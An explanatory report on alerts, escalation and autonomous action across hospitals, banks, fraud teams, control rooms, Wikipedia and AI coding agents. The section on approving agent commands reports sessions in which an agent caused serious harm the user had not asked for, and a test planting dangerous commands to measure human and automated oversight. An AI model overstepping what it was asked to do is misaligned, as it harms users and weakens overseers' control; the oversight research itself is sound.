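Even when clinicians act on a warning, patients may not benefit. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. All had acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of kidney function that hospital staff often miss. The software randomly assigned each patient to an alert or usual care. The alert popped up whenever someone authorized to order treatment opened the patient's record, until that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. It also linked to a list of suggested tests.

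Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of those without alerts. Clinicians had noticed the alerts. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with alerts and 63% of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%, respectively.

These changes were too small to matter much. Only about 4 more patients in every 100 got fluids. If those 4 had been at average risk and fluids had prevented every bad outcome among them, the overall rate would still have fallen by less than 1 percentage point. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall of about 5 points. They also point out that acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so a doctor who believed the alert might still have had nothing useful to do.

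The 765 patients at the two non-teaching hospitals did worse with alerts. In the alert group, 24.3% died, needed dialysis or worsened, compared with 16.3% in the other group, and the death rates were 15.6% and 8.6%. Before any alerts appeared at these two hospitals, Wilson and colleagues had decided to compare hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. They think chance is an unlikely explanation, though they warn against blaming the hospitals' non-teaching status.

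The researchers looked for a cause of the deaths but did not find one. Extra fluids did not explain them, and neither did the number of other alerts or the kind of clinician who received them. Perhaps the alerts distracted staff from more important work, or pushed them to act when doing nothing would have been better. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. But the fraud example in the previous section priced a warning at $1 of someone's time, and this trial suggests that the response to a warning can also cause harm.

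### Requiring a reply

If clinicians dismiss alerts without thinking, requiring a response might help. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 1,963 clinicians. The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which together can cause dangerous bleeding. One group saw a standard commercial alert that needed no reply, while the other saw a custom alert that required one.

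Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25% of the custom alerts, which required a reply, and 28% of the standard ones. The results are uncertain enough that requiring a reply could have had a moderate effect in either direction, but there is no sign that it helped. In a similar trial, an alert that nearly blocked the order had more effect, although a system that does this is doing more than warning.

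### A sepsis alert with a treatment plan

The best trial evidence in favour of a hospital warning comes from Saudi Arabia. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) tested a sepsis alert on 45 wards in five hospitals and analysed 60,055 patients. The software checked breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and issued an alert if at least two were abnormal within 12 hours. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, charge nurse and medical team, and both the nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it. The records system then guided them through a bedside assessment and possible tests and treatments.

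In this stepped-wedge trial, a few wards at a time turned on their alerts, in random order. Until a ward's turn came, the software ran there silently, which is also a way to check an alert before launch. This design lets every ward eventually use the system, but patients with alerts arrive later in the trial, on average, than those without.

That made the results hard to interpret. The rate of in-hospital death within 90 days was almost the same in both groups, at 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without. But after adjusting for differences between wards and over time, the researchers estimated that alerts lowered the risk of death by 15% (95% confidence interval, 7% to 23%).

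Some adjustment was necessary because the trial ran from 2019 to 2021 and the patients with alerts came later in the COVID-19 pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of them were diagnosed with COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the pandemic. If the estimate is right, the system prevented one death for every 206 patients screened, or about one for every 30 who triggered an alert.

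The alerts had side effects too. More patients started dialysis (4.5% against 3.6%), and emergency calls of the kind used for cardiac arrests were more common (1.0% against 0.6%). Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment, rose from 0.5% to 0.6%. These increases remained after adjustment. New infections or colonizations with drug-resistant organisms fell slightly.

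Sepsis has a treatment that works better when it starts early, and this alert came with a plan for giving it, which may explain why it worked when the kidney alert did not. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when it was silent. Another possible reason is that the Saudi alert also went to nurses, whereas the kidney alert went only to people who could order treatment. The two trials differed in many other ways, so we cannot tell from them which of these features mattered.

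### Why weaker studies make alerts look better

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies covering 19,580 patients and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts. Only one study was a randomized trial. Most of the others compared patients treated before and after a hospital introduced its alert system.

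A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of an alert from the effects of other changes over the same period. If deaths from sepsis were already falling, they would probably have kept falling without the alert. Hospitals also tend to introduce alerts together with new treatment protocols, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so an improvement attributed to the alert may be due to the protocol.

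Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, studied three English hospital groups that introduced sepsis screening tools, two digital and one on paper. In a simple comparison, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower afterwards in all three. Once the researchers accounted for existing trends and differences between patients, only one group, which used a digital tool, had a statistically significant immediate drop in the odds, of 17%.

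An alert can also change who counts as a sepsis patient. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 severe cases a year, and 20 of those patients die. A new alert leads staff to diagnose 50 milder cases as well, and 1 of those patients dies. The recorded death rate falls from 20% to 14%, although the alert has saved nobody. Honeyford and colleagues reduced this problem by following everyone admitted with the kinds of infection that can cause sepsis. Several studies in the 2024 review instead selected patients by recorded sepsis diagnosis.

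The choice of outcome matters even in a randomized trial. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) used a language model to check whether emergency doctors had followed the US government's standard for sepsis care. Doctors who received feedback soon after each patient's discharge met the standard for 82.9% of patients, compared with 70.1% in the other group.

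Most of that gain came from a fluid requirement that depends heavily on what doctors write down, so some doctors may have improved their notes more than their care. The trial found no significant difference in deaths or intensive care admissions, but with only 301 patients it could have missed one.

### Warning the person who is about to cause harm

A social media platform can warn the person writing a harmful post instead of its readers or moderators. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week experiment with 219,052 Twitter users. All three researchers worked at Twitter at the time. When users in one group tried to send a reply that the software rated as offensive, they saw a message offering them a chance to review it first. They could edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged. The other group never saw the message.

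Of the replies the prompt interrupted, users sent 69% unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 revisions, 23 made no real change and 18 only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Reviewers judged about a third of the revised replies inoffensive. Altogether, the prompt stopped or cleaned up about 16% of the replies it interrupted.

The number of offensive replies fell by less than that, 6.4%, partly because users in the prompted group saw only about two prompts each, on average, while sending nearly six offensive replies. The same software chose which replies to interrupt and measured the result, so it may have counted some disguised insults as improvements. The total number of replies didn't fall, which suggests that the prompts didn't discourage people from taking part.

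Unlike most hospital alerts, this warning was usually right. In a check before the experiment, reviewers agreed that 95% of the flagged replies were toxic. Twitter also limited each user to two prompts a day. Even so, people became more likely with each prompt to send their reply unchanged. People may get used to approval prompts from AI agents in the same way.

The effect of warning people about punishment can fade as well. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues identified 4,327 Twitter users who regularly used hateful language and followed someone Twitter had just suspended. They sent most of these users one of six public messages saying they could be suspended too, and sent a control group nothing.

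In the week after the warnings, the share of tweets containing hateful words fell by about 10%, from roughly 7% to 6.3%. Messages written to seem legitimate appeared to work best, but the evidence for differences between the six messages was weak. Salon's *Researchers have found a simple way to reduce online hate speech* (2021) reports that the effect had disappeared after a month. The warnings came from accounts with about 100 followers, and the researchers expect official warnings from Twitter to have a larger effect.

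A reduction of this size limits when a warning is worth choosing. If the warning in the earlier fraud example prevented 16% of the harm instead of 30%, it would be the best response only when the chance of fraud was between about 1.6% and 2.4%.

### Scam warnings from banks

Banks face a harder problem when a criminal has persuaded a customer to send money willingly, for example to a fake online shop. In the UK this is called authorised push payment fraud, and Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) put the losses at more than £500 million a year. A customer who trusts the criminal may see the bank's warning as a mistake.

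The evidence that these warnings work is weaker than the hospital evidence. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that, over two months, the Australian bank's customers abandoned payments worth A$48.5 million after seeing an alert. This figure does not measure how much the alerts saved, because some of the payments may have been genuine, and some customers might have changed their minds anyway or paid the criminal another way. A comparison with similar customers who saw no alert would help to separate these possibilities. Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam's *Authorised Payment Fraud* (2026), a guide for governments, does not judge how well individual measures work, partly because success depends so much on local conditions.

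UNSW BusinessThink's *How a bank text message reduces high-cost credit card transactions* describes an experiment with 325,195 credit card accounts at a major Australian bank. Customers in one group got an automatic message about fees immediately after each high-cost transaction, and made fewer such transactions as a result. The message came too late to prevent the first charge, but customers could learn from it. A scam warning, however, has to work the first time, because the victim may lose their savings in one payment.

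Making banks reimburse scam victims may do more to reduce fraud than warning customers. UK rules have required payment companies to reimburse many victims since October 2024. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that scam losses through the UK's main instant payment system fell afterwards by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The rule gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments themselves instead of leaving the decision to a customer who has been deceived.

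### Choosing the recipient, the moment and the next step

A warning should go to someone who can act on it and knows the case. Some of the London doctors got the blood-clot alert for patients they had only just met, and couldn't fill in the form accurately. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes a planned trial involving blood thinners, in which software notifies a specialist pharmacist when it finds an existing prescription that doesn't follow the guidelines. The pharmacist then decides whether to contact the prescriber. This filters out false alarms, so the prescriber should receive fewer messages and have more reason to trust them.

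A warning should arrive while the recipient is making the decision and has time to change it. The London doctors thought a reminder to review antibiotics belonged on the ward round, because the team discussed each patient's drugs then. They wanted the blood-clot reminder in the afternoon.

Suggesting a specific next step also helps. The kidney alert offered the same list of tests for every patient. Wilson and colleagues contrast it with a successful programme for children that identified which of a patient's drugs could damage the kidneys. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an alert at Sanford Health, a US hospital network, for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. The alert removes the risky drug from the order by default and offers naproxen as a replacement, so the doctor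 can accept the change without having to work out an alternative.

### Deciding which warnings to withhold

Every unnecessary warning makes the next one easier to ignore. *Improving acceptance of computerized prescribing alerts in ambulatory care* (2006) describes a system at 31 medical practices around Boston that interrupted prescribers only for its more serious drug alerts. Sanford Health stopped showing its painkiller alerts in surgical areas, where patients take the drugs only briefly. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* suggests that banks warn customers about high-risk payments and drop the warnings from low-risk ones, so that customers don't learn to click past them automatically.

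Poly and colleagues recommend using fewer alerts of the types that doctors usually override for good reasons, including duplicate-drug and allergy alerts. Cutting back a whole category can be dangerous, as allergy alerts show. Almost all of the London prescribers who discussed allergy alerts considered them important, and one called them probably among the most important of all. But in one large study in the review, only about a tenth of allergy alerts involved both a definite match between drug and allergy and a potentially life-threatening reaction. Most of the rest concerned related drugs.

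A hospital could therefore keep interrupting doctors for definite matches with severe reactions, and show other alerts less prominently. Poly and colleagues also suggest not interrupting doctors about drugs the patient has already taken safely. That rule depends on reliable records. In one case, a doctor overrode a vancomycin alert because the patient had supposedly tolerated the antibiotic before, and the patient developed a rash.

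## When to hand the decision to a person

Escalation is worth the delay only if the reviewer has time to look at the case and a realistic chance of deciding it better than the software would. Fraud teams, control room operators and users of AI agents often lack one or both.

### How many cases a fraud team can check

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on one a payments company uses every day. Automatic rules decline the most obvious frauds within milliseconds. Other software then scores the payments that went through and sends the riskiest to investigators, who phone the cardholders. If a payment turns out to be fraudulent, the card is blocked immediately.

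This escalation is useful because the investigator phones the cardholder, who usually knows who made the purchase. The investigator therefore doesn't have to be better than the software at reading spending patterns. But calls are slow. After consulting the company, the researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) used the same limit in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, with data from the payments company Worldline that covered about 200,000 transactions a day.

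With so few checks, the results depend almost entirely on which cards rank highest. In Carcillo and colleagues' data, 0.13% of cards were fraudulent. The share was 23% among cards that scored above 0.95 and 62% among those above 0.99. Between 0.49 and 0.51 it was only 0.35%, so a manager who read a score of 0.5 as a 50% chance of fraud would have sent the team far more honest customers than it could check.

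The usual measures of a fraud detector can also be misleading. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model only on cards that investigators had recently checked. It had by far the worst AUC of the models compared, yet it put more real frauds in its top 100 than models trained mostly on ordinary transactions. They recommend judging a detector by the share of frauds among the cards that investigators have time to check. They also warn that investigators may ignore further alerts after too many false alarms.

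### How a lower threshold fills the queue

Suppose a company processes 100,000 payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and its reviewers can check 100 alerts a day and never misjudge one. The table uses invented figures. The last row shows the detector from the start of this report, which has a precision of 8%.

| Threshold | Alerts per day | Frauds among them | Caught if reviewers take alerts as they arrive | Caught if reviewers take the highest scores first |
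|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Medium | 300 | 75 | 25 | 60 |
| Low | 1,089 | 90 | 8 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag 30 more frauds, but reviewers who take alerts as they arrive catch 52 fewer. Sorting the queue by score avoids that loss but produces no gain, because the other 989 alerts go unread. Unless the company hires more reviewers, it should handle the payments in those alerts another way, such as with a warning or an automatic block.

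Queues grow long even before reviewers run out of time. If cases arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait for a single reviewer is

$$\text{wait} = \frac{u}{1-u}\,s$$

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that cases take up and *s* is the average time per case. At six minutes per case, the wait is 24 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 54 minutes at 90% and almost two hours at 95%. A team that looks slightly underused may therefore be about the right size.

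*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, sets its standard team of six analysts at 80% for one stream of alerts. An alert expires if nobody reaches it in time. Its designers found no public figure for the time per case, so they assumed a median of six minutes. They also assumed that analysts stop 85% of payments from hijacked accounts but only 55% of payments that a criminal has talked the customer into making. The deceived customer really did authorize the payment, so it lacks the traces that a hijacked account leaves on the device.

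### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also run software that looks for money laundering, and analysts decide which alerts to report to the authorities. For *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (2021), Redhead, who used to work on financial crime at HSBC, interviewed 63 specialists and reviewed the published figures. The paper puts the share of false alerts at roughly 70% to 95%. Only 2% to 10% of alerts lead to a report, and law enforcement reportedly finds fewer than a tenth of reports immediately useful. These figures imply that fewer than 1 alert in 100 is immediately useful to law enforcement.

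More recently, *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false. All of these numbers are rough, because closing an alert doesn't prove that the customer is innocent and, as Redhead notes, good data are hard to collect.

A bank can't raise its alert threshold just to keep alerts to a number its staff can review. Redhead reports that the US Treasury's financial crimes agency has fined banks for capping alerts at a number their investigators could handle, because the banks then missed activity they should have reported.

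*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) shows how large the mismatch can be. It assumes that each alert takes 20 minutes to review and that an analyst has six productive hours a day. In one hypothetical scenario, a set of simple rules produces about 533,000 alerts a day, which would take almost 30,000 analysts to review. A machine-learning model produces about 255, enough work for 12 to 14 analysts. Those alerts would be good, but at that setting the model finds only about 3.8% of the laundering, and the analysts couldn't learn about the rest from their queue.

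### Alarm limits in control rooms

Engineers who run refineries and power stations set numerical targets for how many alarms an operator should receive, based on the limits of human attention. The main sources are the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, whose current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarizes the targets from ISA-18.2 and the previous edition of EEMUA 191. In steady operation, each operator's console should average about one alarm every ten minutes. Two in ten minutes is worse than desirable, and more than two is poor.

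Ten minutes is an estimate of how long an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and watch the plant respond before being ready for the next alarm. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, which should occur less than 1% of the time.

Many plants have missed these targets by a wide margin. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, but the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives averages of 1,200 a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that investigators at the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion there in 1994.

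*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), cites that accident and advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. The same test applies to approval prompts, because a user who can't tell what a command would do has no useful way to respond.

The method behind the target of one per ten minutes applies to AI agents, but the number doesn't transfer directly, because most of an agent's questions take less time to answer than a plant fault takes to fix. If checking a command properly takes two minutes, an agent that asks 100 questions a day needs more than three hours of its user's attention. A user who spends only ten minutes on them gives each question an average of six seconds.

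### What flags do to reviewers' decisions

A reviewer with enough time can still make a bad decision. Wikipedia provides unusually clear evidence of how a machine's assessment influences reviewers. Its software estimates how likely each edit is to damage an article, and a tool called RCFilters puts coloured flags on edits that score above certain thresholds. Other editors can then undo them.

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, compared edits just above each threshold with edits just below it on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. Edits with nearly equal scores should be about equally damaging, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is probably the effect of the flag. These are the estimates for the English edition:

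| Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | about 6% | about 17% |
| Likely damaging | about 25% | about 47% |
| Very likely damaging | about 73% | about 80% |

The weakest flag tripled the chance of a revert, although the edits on either side of the threshold were almost the same. Editors still left about 83% of those flagged edits in place, though they may never have opened many of them. The last row is less reliable because bots on some editions revert edits above the highest threshold.

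To see whether the extra reverts were mistakes, the researchers counted how often a third editor undid them. For people editing without an account, the "likely damaging" flag reduced the share of contested reverts from 3.1% to 2.8%, and the strongest flag reduced it from 3.3% to 2.9%. There was no clear change for the weakest flag, or for registered editors without a profile page. This suggests that the flags led reviewers to more bad edits without making the reviewers more careless. However, if a reviewer removes a good edit and nobody notices, that counts as a correct decision under this measure.

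The flags also changed whose edits reviewers removed. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, reviewers reverted 34% of edits by unregistered people and 16% of those by registered editors. Just above it, they reverted 50% and 45%. Reviewers had apparently been overlooking bad edits by registered editors. But the weakest flag widened the gap between registered editors without a profile page (reverts rose from 6% to 18%) and those with one (from 4% to 7%).

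### Approving an agent's commands

People asked to approve an AI agent's commands have done much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

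Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command they were given. An automatic check, which uses an AI model to judge each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers stopped just 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so adding their judgment to the check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, stopping about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, so testers who had reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster. Still, the pattern resembles the one among Twitter users, who became more likely to ignore a prompt each time they saw one. In a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions, people avoid the prompts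 altogether by starting with permission checks turned off.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and users may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a question asked once, before the work begins, about a choice they understand. An agent could ask the user to approve a plan, then ask again only when it needs to depart from that plan.

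The experiment's results warrant caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and an agent that rarely stops to ask is more useful to its customers. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands the automatic check blocked in the same test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had nothing at stake, and someone whose own database was at risk would probably read the prompts more carefully.

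Anthropic's data from real projects partly address the last objection. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm. Even a large correction would not close the experiment's gap. If people working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, still well below 89%.

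Approving a long series of individual commands therefore probably gives weak protection, even if the true detection rate is well above 13.6%. In the earlier fraud example, the employee caught nine frauds in ten. If the employee caught only 14%, escalation would not be the cheapest response at any probability of fraud. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a person who reviews one important decision a day. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

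### Automation bias and the cases left over

Automation bias can make a reviewer too strict or too lenient, depending on what the machine proposes. A reviewer who defers to the machine will remove too many Wikipedia edits when it flags them, and allow too many commands when it prompts for approval to run them.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it. In one experiment, pilots received a false alert telling them to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. In another, air-traffic controllers used a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When it failed, fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they had worked without it.

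Experience doesn't reliably prevent either kind of error, and adding a second crew member didn't help pilots avoid them. In some experiments, automation bias fell when people were held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or were told how the system reaches its advice.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control, the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then spends most of the day monitoring, which is tiring, and gets little practice at running the process. When the automation fails, the hardest cases go to someone whose skills have faded. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated plants need more training than before.

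An AI agent might complete 500 routine steps in a company's accounts and escalate one payment that it can't reconcile. The accountant who gets the question hasn't seen those steps and may not have reconciled an account by hand for a year. As agents improve, they will escalate fewer cases, and those cases will tend to be harder.

This seems to conflict with the evidence from Claude Code, where people were asked too many easy questions. Both problems are real, but more routine prompts are a poor way to keep people in practice, because they soon stop reading the prompts. It is probably better to ask rarely and maintain reviewers' skills separately, for example by having them complete some cases from start to finish. A company can also plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, to measure how many its reviewers catch.

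### What a good handover contains

The reviewer should be able to decide without repeating all the agent's work. For money-laundering alerts, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists the rule or score that caused the alert, the threshold it crossed, the transactions involved, the customer's background and previous alerts, and the bank's relevant policies. The analyst can then close the alert, keep watching the account or open an investigation.

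Monitoring an account is useful when the evidence is suggestive but little money has moved. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who pass criminals' money through their own accounts. Three analysts who used it for a month said that in such cases they could monitor the account for a few weeks, because flagged accounts often showed clearer signs of wrongdoing in that time.

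The system also gave the analysts a written explanation of each alert, which they said made sorting alerts less mentally demanding. The share of alerts that proved worth pursuing rose from 61% to 89%, but that reflects the whole system, including better detection. Nobody tested whether the explanations led to better decisions. A fluent explanation could make a false alert more convincing, so a handover should include the evidence against the system's conclusion and let the reviewer open the original records.

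If an AI agent asks for approval by showing only a line of code, the user has to work out what the code does, why the agent chose it and what could go wrong. A better request might read: "I'd like to delete the folder 'Invoices 2019', which has 4,100 files and no backup. You asked me to clear out old records, but I don't know whether you still need these for tax. I could archive them instead. If I don't hear from you by five, I'll leave the folder alone and finish the rest."

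In that message, the agent states the action and its consequences, and separates what the user authorized from what it is guessing. It asks a question that only the user can answer. It also offers a safer alternative, which often helps more than a yes-or-no choice.

### While the system waits

An agent that has asked a question can usually carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It should ask before starting anything unsafe to leave half done, such as moving a database, and combine related questions where it can.

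Every escalation needs a deadline, which depends on when the harm would occur and how long a person needs to prevent it. If a payment leaves the bank at noon and a proper check takes 20 minutes, a request that reaches the reviewer at 11:50 is too late. The system should send the request earlier, or pass it to a second person while there is still time.

Designers should also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. An agent that asks to take a risky step and gets no reply should normally not take it, unless the user has agreed otherwise. But a problem that the agent has found may need a decision even if nobody replies. In the fraud example with four responses, if no employee is available and a warning would go unread, the shop must either approve or decline the payment. Approving costs 400*p* on average and declining costs 40(1 − *p*), so the software should decline when the chance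 of fraud is above 1/11, or about 9%. With an employee on duty, it would decline without asking only if the chance were above 40%.

A late answer can be dangerous too. If the user approves the deletion the next morning, a colleague may have put new files in the folder overnight. The agent should check that the folder still matches its description in the request, and ask again if it doesn't.

The software should record requests that expire unanswered separately from refusals. If it logs them as refusals, managers may believe that somebody considered each case and said no. A rising number of expired requests is an early sign that the agent is sending more requests than its reviewers can answer.

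## When a system may act on its own

When a decision can't wait for a reviewer, or a reviewer would add too little to justify the delay, a designer may let the system act first and leave people to correct its mistakes. Several systems have worked this way for years with good results, but others have done serious damage.

### Choosing an acceptable error rate

Since 2010, ClueBot NG, a bot that volunteers run on the English Wikipedia, has undone vandalism without human approval. Its neural network, trained on edits that people had classified, scores each new edit. If the score is above a threshold, the bot reverts the edit, usually within seconds, and leaves the editor a message.

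The bot's operators based the threshold on the share of good edits they were willing to revert by mistake, rather than on the harm each kind of error does. After choosing that limit, they ran the software on a separate set of classified edits and picked the lowest threshold that kept mistakes within it. As with the hospitals' sepsis cut-offs, the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. In 2010 the limit was 0.25%, which one participant in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) described as generally accepted. At that setting the bot caught about 55% of vandalism. The operators later lowered the limit to 0.1%, which reduced the share caught to about 40%.

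Suppose 5% of edits are vandalism. Out of 100,000 edits, the bot would correctly revert 2,750 and wrongly revert about 238 at the old setting, so about 8% of its reverts would be wrong. At the new setting, it would correctly revert 2,000 and wrongly revert 95. By choosing the new setting, the operators would give up 750 correct reverts to avoid about 143 wrong ones, which implies that they considered a wrong revert at least five times as bad as leaving vandalism for a person to remove.

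Editors undid about 16% of the bot's reverts in its early years and about 8% by June 2023, according to Samwalton9-WMF's *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?* (2023), a discussion among Wikimedia staff and volunteers. Some of those editors were probably vandals restoring their own work, so the true error rate is lower. The bot's maintainer knew of no retraining or threshold change that would explain the fall. Over the same period, the bot's reverts fell from about 2,000 a day to fewer than 200. A fixed threshold can evidently produce different results as the mix of edits changes.

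A threshold that works on one wiki may also fail on another. The Wikimedia Foundation offers a similar tool, Automoderator, which each language edition can choose to turn on. The Foundation's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* applied a threshold that staff expected to give a 1% error rate, based on the Indonesian Wikipedia, to a week of edits on the Simple English Wikipedia. Automoderator would have reverted at least 500 of 4,508 edits, roughly as many as all the people and bots on that wiki actually reverted. The staff concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for Simple English.

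ClueBot NG also has rules that limit what it does after identifying an edit as vandalism. Its logs for two days in August 2023 list 363 such edits. It reverted 273, and other editors got to 28 first. It left the remaining 62 alone because it had already reverted once, or because the editor had a long record or had created the page. An honest editor can therefore restore a reverted edit without the bot reverting it again. But during the 2010 trial, one participant complained that new users felt like prey to a machine and then faced an arduous appeal.

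### What early action prevents

ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these breakdowns as a natural experiment. Wikipedia took almost twice as long to revert an edit while the bot was down, but people eventually removed the vandalism. The bot therefore mainly reduced how long readers saw vandalism and spared volunteers the work of removing it.

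Removing something quickly can also affect what people do next. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West studied 412 million Facebook comments by US adults. Facebook's software scores each comment by how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement. It hides comments that score above one threshold, so people see them only if they choose to show all comments. If a comment scores above a higher threshold, the software deletes it and warns the commenter. Commenters who have recently broken the rules also can't post for a day.

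People whose comments Facebook deletes are probably more aggressive than average, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. The researchers instead compared comments just above the deletion threshold with comments just below it, much as the study of Wikipedia's coloured flags did. The complication was that Facebook deleted some comments below the threshold, for instance after users reported them, and spared some above it. A method called fuzzy regression discontinuity corrects for this:

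$$\text{effect of deletion} = \frac{\text{jump in later violations at the threshold}}{\text{jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold}}$$

Suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points, and people just above it later commit 0.05 fewer violations on average. Only half of them had a comment deleted because of the threshold, so each deletion must have prevented an average of 0.1 violations. The result applies only to comments near the threshold.

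In threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, deleting a comment prevented about 0.95 later violations, compared with an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. Most of that effect (0.88) remained when the researchers excluded the person whose comment was deleted, so deletion seems to have kept other people from joining in. Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads.

First-time offenders committed about half as many violations over the following week (0.12 fewer, from an average of 0.23). They also wrote about 4.6 fewer comments, from an average of 13. After four weeks their commenting had largely recovered, but they still committed fewer violations. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on any of these measures.

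Deletion came with a warning, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. It also counted a violation only when Facebook hid or deleted a comment, and some people may have learned to word their threats in ways the software missed. The study didn't check how many of the deleted comments were harmless, so it measures a benefit of automatic deletion but not the harm done by its mistakes. Cheng worked for Meta, which owns Facebook.

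### Acting alone without acting at once

An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and treats a dangerously fast rhythm with rapid electrical pulses (pacing) or a shock. The patient may be unconscious within seconds, so the device can't rely on getting approval first. But a 2012 trial of 1,500 patients, MADIT-RIT, found that the usual settings made it act too readily.

With conventional settings, the device began treatment after 2.5 seconds at a heart rate of 170 to 199 beats per minute, and after 1 second at higher rates. In a second group, it treated only rates of 200 or more. In a third, it waited longer, for up to a minute at the lower rates. The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) gives these results:

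| Setting | Patients with a wrong treatment | Patients with a correct treatment | Risk of death compared with conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 21% | 27% | – |
| Higher rate | 4% | 13% | 55% lower |
| Longer delay | 6% | 8% | 44% lower |

The reduction in deaths with the longer delay was not quite statistically significant. BMJ's *Novel ICD programming reduces mortality* (2013) reports that fainting was no more common with either new setting.

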